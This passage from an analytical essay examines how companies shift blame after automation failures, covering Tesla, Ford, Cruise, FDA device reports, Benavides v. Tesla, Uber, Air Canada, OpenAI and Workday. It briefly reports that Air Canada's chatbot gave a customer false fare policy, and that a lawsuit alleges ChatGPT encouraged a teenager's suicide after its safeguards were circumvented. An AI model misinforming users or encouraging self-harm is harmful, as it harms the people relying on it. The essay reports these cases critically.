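The public fields don't establish whether the software stopped the car, the driver braked, or the driver became ill and the car stopped in response, because "Engaged" covers any moment in the 30 seconds before the crash. The narrative field might, but Tesla has redacted it. Lambert writes that Tesla always ends up blaming the driver. The public can't confirm this from the redacted reports, because any such blame would appear in the narrative, and so can't tell whether Tesla's account is biased or accurate.

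Reports on driverless taxis are often more open. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September 2026 narrative from the driverless taxi company Waymo, with only the date and places masked. A Waymo car was waiting at a red light in Atlanta when a passenger car hit it from behind, and a Waymo passenger alleged a moderate injury. The narrative describes both vehicles' movements and confirms that the automated system was engaged. It doesn't state who was at fault, though most readers could infer it from these details.

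Tesla publishes at least some narratives for its own taxis. In The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, a car in Dallas drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph, and one of the two riders alleged that they had sought medical care. The summary leaves out whether the system detected the pothole or should have slowed down. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, mentions another Tesla filing classed as a remote operator collision, a label that draws attention to staff instead of software. None of these descriptions is obviously wrong, but a reader without the vehicle's log can't tell what they left out.

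NHTSA estimates that a company spends about two hours on each crash report, including 20 minutes of a lawyer's time, and that the agency's analysts review most reports in about 15 minutes. The agency also reads police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, and can open an investigation. In the simple cost model described earlier, a company deciding whether to slant its account would have to guess which few crashes the agency will examine more closely.

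### Why the counts depend on what the car sends back

A company can only report the crashes it knows about. Some cars signal an airbag deployment to their maker almost at once, while the makers of other cars have to wait for a complaint. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer may report more crashes because it has better data, and that the agency's figures don't represent all crashes.

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 showed that a manufacturer can be unaware of serious crashes involving its own driver assistance system. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal investigator, found that Ford learned of the first crash, in San Antonio, from a message board post and of the second, in Philadelphia, when the NTSB contacted it. According to Consumer Reports,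 the delays were two weeks and a month, respectively.

Ford was collecting data from these cars for other purposes. One program recorded the San Antonio trip until five and a half minutes before the crash. Another, which tracked where the driver was looking, sent its last sample six seconds before impact. Neither program transmitted airbag deployments. The NTSB noted that NHTSA's archived data contained 35 incidents from Ford, and concluded that crashes involving driver assistance were probably underreported. About 12% of all such reports came from complaints and claims, and less than 3% each came from the media, police and field reports.

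Consumer Reports argued that a company that can monitor its vehicles should have to find and report their crashes. NHTSA replied that "notice" already includes information from any source. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that has arranged not to receive crash data gets no notice. Under the rule, a company that looks less carefully for crashes has fewer to report. Carmakers might choose not to receive the data for cost or privacy reasons, and nothing in the NTSB's findings suggests that Ford was trying to avoid reporting.

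Companies with good crash data can also report late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because it had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. The order then in force required reports within one or five days of the company receiving notice of a crash. Tesla told the agency that the delays were due to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. That may well be true, but checking it would require Tesla's internal records of when the data arrived and who saw it.

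The counts also lack any measure of how far people drove. A hypothetical comparison of two carmakers shows how badly this can mislead:

| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable crashes that happened | 100 | 100 |
| Crashes the maker learned of and reported | 95 | 20 |
| Miles driven with the system on | 1,000 million | 200 million |
| Reports per million miles | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 0.1 | 0.5 |

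B's system crashes five times as often per mile as A's, but its maker hears about only a fifth of the crashes. By raw count, A still looks nearly five times as dangerous, and adjusting for mileage only makes the two look about equal. So report counts can't show that Tesla's system is the most dangerous because it has 85% of the reports, or that Ford's BlueCruise is safe because it has 35 incidents. Lambert accepts that Tesla probably has the most miles. NHTSA says it didn't design the program for "apples-to-apples" comparisons and can ask for mileage when it investigates.

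### When investigators check a carmaker's account

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that the probable cause of both Ford crashes was the driver's failure to respond, due partly to overreliance on the automation. The San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, was probably using her phone, and was travelling about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone.

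Investigators also cited Ford's design. The San Antonio crash happened partly because the car's systems could not detect and respond to the stationary vehicle. In Philadelphia, BlueCruise allowed the excessive speed. Brief glances at the road were also enough to satisfy the driver monitoring system. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver glanced at the road three times, for a total of one second. Each glance reset the warning timer, and the system classed him as attentive.

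Ford's statement, carried by ArcaMax, said that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and called alcohol impairment "a key factor in these incidents". The claim about alcohol fits the Philadelphia crash, but in San Antonio the NTSB ruled out intoxication of the Ford driver as a factor. The impaired person there was the man who died in the stationary car, and investigators said only that his drinking might explain why he had stopped. The claim about defects may be literally correct, since the systems could have worked as Ford designed them, but the NTSB criticised the design. Ford promised to consider the recommendations, but its account of the causes departs from the findings in its own favour. This is a fairly clear case of biased attribution, whether or not anyone intended it.

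Even this independent investigation relied on Ford. Without the company's help in retrieving data from the cars, neither the NTSB nor the police could have determined that BlueCruise was on. In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise module recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, but police footage showed its hazard lights flashing afterwards, and the NTSB never established why there was no recording.

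### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked, hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Much of what the public knows about Cruise's response comes from a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise commissioned and published in January 2024. By the time Cruise first met city officials the morning after the crash, more than 100 of its employees knew that its car had dragged a pedestrian. In meetings that day with the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, staff planned to play the full video rather than explain what it showed. Connection problems probably prevented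 some officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud.

Cruise's written report to NHTSA that day, required under the Standing General Order, described the first impact but omitted the dragging, as did the ten-day update. Cruise also showed journalists footage that ended before the car moved again. On 24 October, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles and hadn't disclosed the second movement. Cruise insisted it had shown the department the whole video.

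Three settlements followed in 2024:

| Authority | Reason | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | Withholding information about the crash | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | A false report intended to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 |

The NHTSA settlement also required a plan for better reporting, and the Justice Department settlement deferred prosecution for three years. The payments total about $2.1 million. Losing the permits cost far more, because Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide and cut about a quarter of its staff.

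A human driver caused the first collision, but early reports risked giving the impression that Cruise's robotaxi had run the pedestrian down. According to the review, Cruise's leaders were so intent on correcting that impression that they neglected the rest of what happened. None of it would have happened without the other driver, but the dragging and the injuries it added also required the pullover manoeuvre by Cruise's software. Cruise's account correctly attributed the first collision to the human driver but left out the dragging.

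The review blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but it found no proof that employees had intended to deceive regulators. Its criticisms deserve considerable trust because they went against Cruise, which was paying for the review. The finding about intent deserves less because it favored Cruise, and Cruise later admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence the investigation. Cruise made that admission as part of a deal to avoid prosecution, but companies are usually reluctant to admit to something so serious.

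The case also bears on NHTSA's argument for dropping the one-day deadline. Cruise contacted the agency promptly, as NHTSA says most companies do after a noteworthy crash, but a complete account came only later, from video that the company couldn't rewrite.

### How the FDA records harm from medical devices

Medical device manufacturers have reported to the FDA for much longer. They generally have 30 days to report that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way likely to do so if it happened again. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

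Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but they normally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer. The FDA therefore often learns of an injury from the company that made the device, although doctors and patients may also report to the FDA directly. The manufacturer also investigates and adds its own conclusion, which may be that the device met its specifications or that someone used it incorrectly. Filing a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm.

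FDA guidance defines use error partly as an action or omission by the user that the manufacturer did not expect. A nurse who misreads a confusing screen has made a use error, but the screen may be the reason, and the nurse need not have been careless. The reporting rules list user error, along with poor design and labelling, among the ways a device can contribute to harm, so a manufacturer can't avoid reporting a serious injury by blaming the user. But its report may leave out the reason for the mistake, as crash reports may for drivers' mistakes.

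In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 reports from 2015 to 2021 about devices that use machine learning. They classified 93% as problems with the device and 7% as problems with its use. Most of the device problems involved input data, such as poor images, and these problems contributed to 82% of all events. If manufacturers routinely blamed users, one would expect a larger share of use problems.

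The use problems were about four times as likely to involve harm as the device problems. That may be because device faults are often caught before they reach a patient, while use errors happen at the bedside. The reporting rules may also explain some of the difference. A manufacturer must report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody was hurt, but it generally needn't report a harmless use error. Leaving out those harmless errors makes use errors look more dangerous than they are.

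Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined devices that the FDA authorised between 2010 and 2023. They linked 943 reports to 823 devices, but a handful of products accounted for nearly all of the reports. Many reports lacked basic information. The form's categories suited broken hardware better than typical machine learning failures, such as a model becoming less accurate when its patients differ from those in its training data. A hospital may not notice such a decline, because each individual result looks normal. It then has no event to report, so a lack of reports does not show that a device is safe.

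### Surgical navigation and the manufacturers' replies

In February 2026, Reuters published *As AI enters the operating room*, an investigation based partly on these reports. It found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of those reports mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

The main example was TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its maker, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added AI in 2021 and advertised the change as "a leap forward". In the roughly three years before that, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, with at least ten people injured by November 2025. Several reports alleged that the system had given surgeons the wrong position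 for their instruments.

Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, replied that the reports showed only that the system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connected the AI to any injury. The first point fairly describes what MAUDE can establish. Reports rose after the AI was added, but surgeons may also have used the system more often or become more willing to report problems with it. Nobody can calculate whether the risk rose without knowing how many operations took place before and after the AI was added.

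Integra's second point is harder to assess from outside. The company has an obvious interest in it, but the reports aren't enough to refute it. Comparing recordings of the position TruDi displayed with scans of where the injury occurred would provide much better evidence.

Reuters also found reports that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some of the incidents. That may be true, but the phrase doesn't specify whether the display was confusing.

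## Court cases on automation claims and fault

A plaintiff in an American lawsuit can often make a manufacturer explain how a display worked, which a patient who simply doubts the company's report of "user confusion" cannot do. During discovery, the stage before trial, each side must hand over relevant documents and data, and its employees answer questions under oath. The company therefore loses some control over the evidence that others use to check its account.

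A 2016 Tesla video opened by stating that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". A Tesla engineer later testified during discovery that the company had staged the video to show abilities the system didn't have, the law professor Robertson (2024) recounts in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*. Drivers had taken control several times during filming.

Much evidence of this kind stays private because companies settle. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui, 2025) reports that Tesla had won two trials over alleged design flaws and settled at least four other cases before trial. Settlements are often confidential, and a company has most reason to settle when its documents look bad, so the cases that reach a verdict are not a representative sample. *Benavides v. Tesla* reached a verdict because both sides turned down settlement offers.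 The plaintiffs say they refused a confidential settlement so that the public would learn what had happened. Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports that Tesla refused to settle for $60 million.

### The Key Largo crash

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a mostly unlit two-lane road that ends at a T-junction. Autopilot was on and had limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

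The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists the undisputed facts. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alert and never applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the collision and showed only a visual alert. McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away.

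Data about McGee's earlier trips also came out, showing that Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention in the three months he owned the car. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and switch Autopilot on again. On the last trip, it had already locked him out once and was one chime away from doing so again. Tesla could use this data to show that McGee habitually ignored warnings, while the plaintiffs could use it to show that Tesla had recorded the misuse and let it continue.

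The victims' side had first sued McGee, who settled. Tesla argued that he was the sole cause of the crash. Judge Beth Bloom rejected that argument before trial, because an injury can have more than one legal cause and McGee had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She let a jury hear the claims of defective design and failure to warn. But as Stempel (2025) reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, she dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim, which rested most directly on what Tesla had told the public.

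### The missing crash data

After a serious crash, a Tesla normally sends the company a "snapshot" of what its cameras and sensors recorded. The plaintiffs began asking for this data in May 2023. Tesla replied that it had searched its servers and that the car had apparently never sent one. In 2024, the plaintiffs recovered the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. A hacker known as greentheonly found the snapshot on one of them, along with confirmation that Tesla had received a copy moments after the crash. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

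The police had not obtained the data either. Thadani and Siddiqui report that in 2019 a Tesla technician told the highway patrol's investigator that it was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never powered on the computer holding the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence against it. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the company's own copy.

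The plaintiffs called this a cover-up and asked the court to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial. Judge Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent but that the evidence did not show it had wilfully withheld the data (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions*, 2025). She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data.

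Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* states that the judge in *Benavides* later sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations, but it appears to have confused two cases. Bolado (2025), in *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*, attributes those sanctions to a Florida state judge in another lawsuit, over documents about vehicle testing. In the order, quoted by CleanTechnica (2025), the state judge found that Tesla had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of instructions to produce the documents. Tesla had handed over 123,000 pages four days before the sanctions hearing began.

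Both sides claimed that the recovered data helped them. In the video that the hacker made from the snapshot, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at 62 mph. McGee could have seen the junction some 11 seconds before he reached it, which is why Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told jurors that the company would "never think about hiding" the data. The plaintiffs said that the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet, nearly four seconds away. An alert at 350 feet might have given McGee enough time to slow down considerably, whereas one at 170 feet would have left a distracted driver almost no time to brake, although the car could have begun braking by itself. The data were a much better record of the sequence of events than McGee's memory, but the jury still had to decide which failure mattered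 more.

### How Tesla's marketing reached the jury

The plaintiffs relied on statements from Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk. In 2016, Musk said that the car's radar would detect any dense object in its path, even "an alien spaceship", and that the car should not hit it. Two days before the crash, he predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe, although he said that for at least six more months the system would still need to detect hands on the wheel.

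There was no evidence that McGee had heard any of this. He testified that he did not think Musk's statements had influenced his decision to buy the car, although he had probably watched videos online, including one of Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel. He also testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and would not stop for a stop sign, but believed it would stop for a parked car. If he did believe this, he was wrong about the ability that mattered most in this crash.

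Under Florida law, the statements were relevant even if McGee had never heard them. One test for a defective design is whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, and advertising shapes those expectations. Bloom therefore admitted statements about Autopilot in general and excluded those only about future or fully self-driving cars. Tesla (2025) complained in a post-trial motion that the plaintiffs' lawyers repeatedly ignored this limit. According to the same motion, Bloom ruled at the end of the evidence that Musk's statements could not support punitive damages, because McGee had not heard them and so they had not caused the crash.

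Evidence that ordinary consumers were confused was limited. In a German survey commissioned by Tesla, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. The plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings conceded that she had no scientific study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users. The American insurers' telephone survey had found that the name had a clearer effect, but it included no question about whether people thought the car would brake for a parked vehicle.

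### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, and Tesla owed a third of that, with $19.5 million going to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

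Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Most of the money depends on the punitive damages, as these possible results show (in millions of dollars):

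| Result of the appeal | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | 42.6 | 200 | 242.6 |
| Florida's cap applies at three times Tesla's compensation | 42.6 | 127.8 | 170.4 |
| Punitive damages may only equal the compensation | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.2 |
| No punitive damages | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 |
| The court finds Tesla not liable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the court doesn't reduce the compensation, refusing the $60 million settlement will have left Tesla better off only if the company avoids all or nearly all of the punitive damages.

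Several outside groups support Tesla. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia argue that excessive punitive damages discourage innovation, and the Chamber objects to any duty to install features not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That does not follow, because a party responsible for a third of a harm can still have behaved recklessly.

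Tesla has a better argument against punitive damages, which Florida allows only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court found that similar complaints about Autopilot in a 2018 Model 3 did not meet that standard. Federal courts normally follow such decisions when they apply state law. But *Banner* does not decide whether Tesla owes compensatory damages, which do not require proof of gross negligence.

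### Why the duty to supervise does not settle fault

Carmakers argue that a driver who fails to supervise a driver assistance system is fully responsible for the crash. Robertson, writing before the *Benavides* verdict, argues that this is probably wrong under existing law. The driver is liable for driving negligently and the manufacturer for selling a defective product, so a court that finds the driver negligent has not yet decided whether the car was defective. If it was, courts in most states can divide liability by comparative fault, although Robertson notes that Ohio does not apply comparative fault to strict product liability.

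She also argues that the manufacturer should bear some of the responsibility, because supervised automation tends to produce the inattention that makes it dangerous. In 2013, Google let employees commute in cars with an experimental highway driving system and filmed them. One worked on a laptop, another put on makeup, and a third slept for 27 minutes at about 60 mph. Google dropped the product and concentrated on cars that would not need a driver. Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying problem in a 1983 paper on industrial automation. When a machine takes over the easy parts of a job, the remaining parts become harder for the operator. Drivers may also never learn from their mistakes if the car keeps correcting them.

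If a company can foresee this, it can design for it, for instance by monitoring the driver better. Robertson adds that companies make the problem worse when they use advertising to encourage trust and manuals to disclaim responsibility, which she calls the driver's double bind. Her argument is close to Elish's point about a moral crumple zone, but Robertson identifies a legal claim that the driver's victims can bring.

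Tesla's best arguments are about causation. McGee held the accelerator down, which overrode part of the system he now says he relied on. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot, and Cummings admitted that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have reached for his phone without it. In the 75 seconds before the crash, the car gave him one audible and four visual warnings. He never read the owner's manual, and under Florida precedent, someone who did not read a warning generally cannot show that its inadequacy caused an injury.

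Tesla also argues that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Its tests of the most advanced models found that none would have avoided a collision at McGee's speed. Tesla says that punishing a company that offers more safety features than its competitors would discourage all of them from offering any. Its argument is serious on automatic braking but weaker on where Autopilot would operate, because Cadillac's Super Cruise was already restricted to the roads it was designed for. The NTSB had recommended such limits to six carmakers, including Tesla, in 2017. In its manual, Tesla told drivers to use the steering function only on highways and other limited-access roads, yet McGee was able to switch it on where he crashed.

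The plaintiffs' experts conceded that a location limit would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. The plaintiffs' case depended on claims that he would have watched the road if the car had not been steering for him, or that he would have changed his habits if Tesla had locked him out for a week after three violations. These claims are plausible but can't be proved. A jury that accepted them but was still angry with McGee might well have assigned Tesla about one third of the fault. Robertson had expected carmakers to face "primary liability", perhaps reduced for the driver's fault, but the jury put most of the responsibility on the driver.

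The plaintiffs may also have benefited from the fact that neither victim was driving. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* contrasts the case with the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. When the victim was not the driver, jurors who blame only the careless driver leave an innocent person uncompensated.

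### California's case against the names

In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The DMV did not have to connect the advertising to a crash. After a hearing in 2025, an administrative law judge found the terms misleading and recommended a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The DMV adopted the findings in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any suspension of sales.

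Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of Full Self-Driving in 2024. In early 2026 it stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and the DMV dropped the threatened suspension. Tesla also went to court to overturn the finding that it had advertised falsely. It had said publicly that no customer had come forward with a problem. But customers who believe a misleading name have no reason to complain until something goes wrong, and by then the company may blame them.

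A California law in force since 2023 also bans names or marketing that would lead a reasonable person to think a partly automated car is autonomous. The DMV case shows that a regulator can get a name changed without first proving that the name had caused an injury. The remedy did nothing for people who had bought the cars under the old names, and Tesla paid no fine.

### Blaming an employee, a chatbot, a user and a customer

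Other organisations have put the blame in different places, and courts have responded in different ways.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the inattention of the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures, poor supervision of its drivers and failure to guard against their complacency. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had reduced the crew from two people to one.

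In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors in another county charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, so no jury in their case assigned Uber a percentage of fault. The criminal outcome fits the idea of the moral crumple zone unusually well, but prosecutors, not Uber, made the charging decisions. Proving that one person looked away is generally easier than proving that a company's many decisions about staffing and software amounted to a crime.

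In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this. When Moffatt sought the difference, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled that this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", which it called "a remarkable submission". Press accounts sometimes attribute these words to the airline, but they are the tribunal's. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and found that a customer had no reason to trust one part of it more than another. It awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.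 The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply to most companies that use a chatbot to answer customers.

Sixteen-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had weakened its safeguards. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and attributed the harm, to the extent that anything could be said to have caused it, partly to his "misuse" of the product. It cited terms of use that required parental consent for minors and prohibited users from getting around its safety measures. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

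OpenAI's answer to the complaint lists defences that the company still has to prove. Both sides quoted different parts of the same chat logs. If the count of 100 is right, it is relevant evidence that the safeguards sometimes worked, but it doesn't show what effect the other messages had. Misuse is also a weak defence when the manufacturer could have foreseen it, and OpenAI had measures for users in distress because it expected to have such users. Tesla could at least argue that McGee was a licensed adult with a legal duty to control his car.

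Workday, which sells recruitment software, says its customers make the hiring decisions. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used its software and was rejected each time. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it was neither an employer nor an employment agency. Mobley's complaint quoted the company's product descriptions, including a claim that the software could automatically reject candidates or move them forward.

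In July 2024, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent if they had given its software their traditional role of rejecting applicants. She relied on the allegation that the tools took part in decisions rather than merely applying employers' criteria. In May 2025, she provisionally let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. Workday may be right that some customers use the tools only to sort applications that a person then reads. Discovery can show how each customer configured the software and how often a person looked at an application before it was rejected.

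### How much the automation claims mattered

These cases differ in how directly the result depended on an automation claim. In the DMV case, the offence was the claim itself. Such a claim was also central to an arbitration that Thadani and Siddiqui describe. Tesla owner Marc Dobin won back the $10,600 he had paid for Full Self-Driving because the company hadn't delivered the features it promised. Robertson recommends more legal claims like Dobin's because they make overstatement expensive before anyone gets hurt.

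Such claims are harder to bring for large groups. Owners in California have sued Tesla as a class over its "self-driving" statements. Law360's *Tesla Says Certified Class Did Not Prove Members Saw 'Self-Driving' Claim* (2026) reports that Tesla has asked an appeals court to undo the class, arguing that the plaintiffs had not shown that the buyers were exposed to the statements. McGee's testimony about Musk shows why the objection has some force. A false statement cannot have changed the mind of a customer who never encountered it, although some customers might have heard it second-hand through news reports or friends.

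Workday's product descriptions helped Mobley survive an early motion to dismiss because they contradicted the company's account of who decides. They would matter much less at trial if records showed that people had reviewed the rejections. Automation claims played hardly any part in the cases against Uber's driver, Air Canada and OpenAI. Vasquez, the driver, was an employee with assigned duties, Moffatt relied on a specific answer about fares, and the Raines' case is mainly about how ChatGPT behaved.

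In *Benavides*, the marketing probably helped the plaintiffs, but there was probably enough evidence about Autopilot's design for a jury to hold Tesla liable without it. The plaintiffs could still have argued that Autopilot should not have worked on that road, that it monitored drivers poorly, and that its warnings were inadequate. It is unclear from the verdict which of these theories persuaded the jury. Tesla says that Musk's statements probably influenced the jury a great deal, but its request for a new trial depends on that claim, since an error that made no difference would not justify one. The plaintiffs' lawyers evidently thought the statements mattered too, since they began their closing argument with them. The statements most likely made McGee's trust in the car seem reasonable and Tesla's warnings seem insincere, which would have raised Tesla's share of the fault or the damages.

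On that reading, the design was the main ground for liability, and the advertising contributed to the size of the verdict. A company could respond by changing its advertising and keeping the same weak driver monitoring. It would then look more honest in court, but it would still be selling the feature that the plaintiffs blamed.

### Laws that limit blame-shifting

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This would rule out claiming in court that an AI system went rogue, and probably an argument like Air Canada's. Other defences remain, including that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person was at fault. Tesla could still blame McGee, for example, and OpenAI could still blame a user. The law does not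 restrict what a company tells reporters.

The law stops defendants from blaming the machine, which may lead some of them to blame people more. A defence lawyer could encourage a real jury to shift the machine's share of the blame to the user or the victim, as some of the mock jurors did. But victims would be worse off if the law let defendants blame the machine.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive deals more directly with evidence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it will apply to products put on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Once an injured person has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective unless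 the defendant proves otherwise. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

In *Benavides*, a Florida case, the plaintiffs failed to get a ruling that the car was defective because they couldn't prove that Tesla had hidden the missing snapshot data on purpose. Under the directive, failure to comply with a disclosure order can trigger the presumption of a defect without proof of bad faith. A company that loses its logs would then be in a worse position than one that keeps them. In the cost model, withholding records would no longer reliably reduce the chance of being contradicted, because the court could presume a defect anyway.

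Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim also does not fall because a third party, such as a driver, contributed to the harm, although it may fall if the victim was careless. Under such a rule, Tesla would be liable to the *Benavides* victims for the full $129 million in compensation and would have to recover McGee's share from him. (European courts usually award far less, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages.) Blaming the driver would then save the company money only if the driver could pay. Courts must also consider how a product was presented, so advertising can count as evidence of a defect. A company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

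But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals, such as injury, property damage and the loss of personal data. It would not help a business like PocketOS that lost commercial records, or a passenger like Moffatt who lost only money. Job applicants who suffer discrimination would also have to rely on other laws.

Colorado addressed that last group in 2026 with a law that governs how fault for automated decisions is divided between developers and deployers. Where fault depends on each company's part in the decision, a developer in Workday's position would try to show that its customer had chosen the settings and approved the rejections. The customer would cite the developer's claims about what the software could do by itself. Each would have a reason to disclose records that the other might prefer to keep private, and a rejected applicant could use the records from both.

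## Company statements that blame users or staff

When a company uses an AI tool that it also sells, no outside supplier or customer has records that could contradict the company's account. Outsiders have to rely on what the company publishes and what its employees tell reporters. Those accounts differed sharply after a December 2025 failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division.

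### How Amazon sold and promoted Kiro

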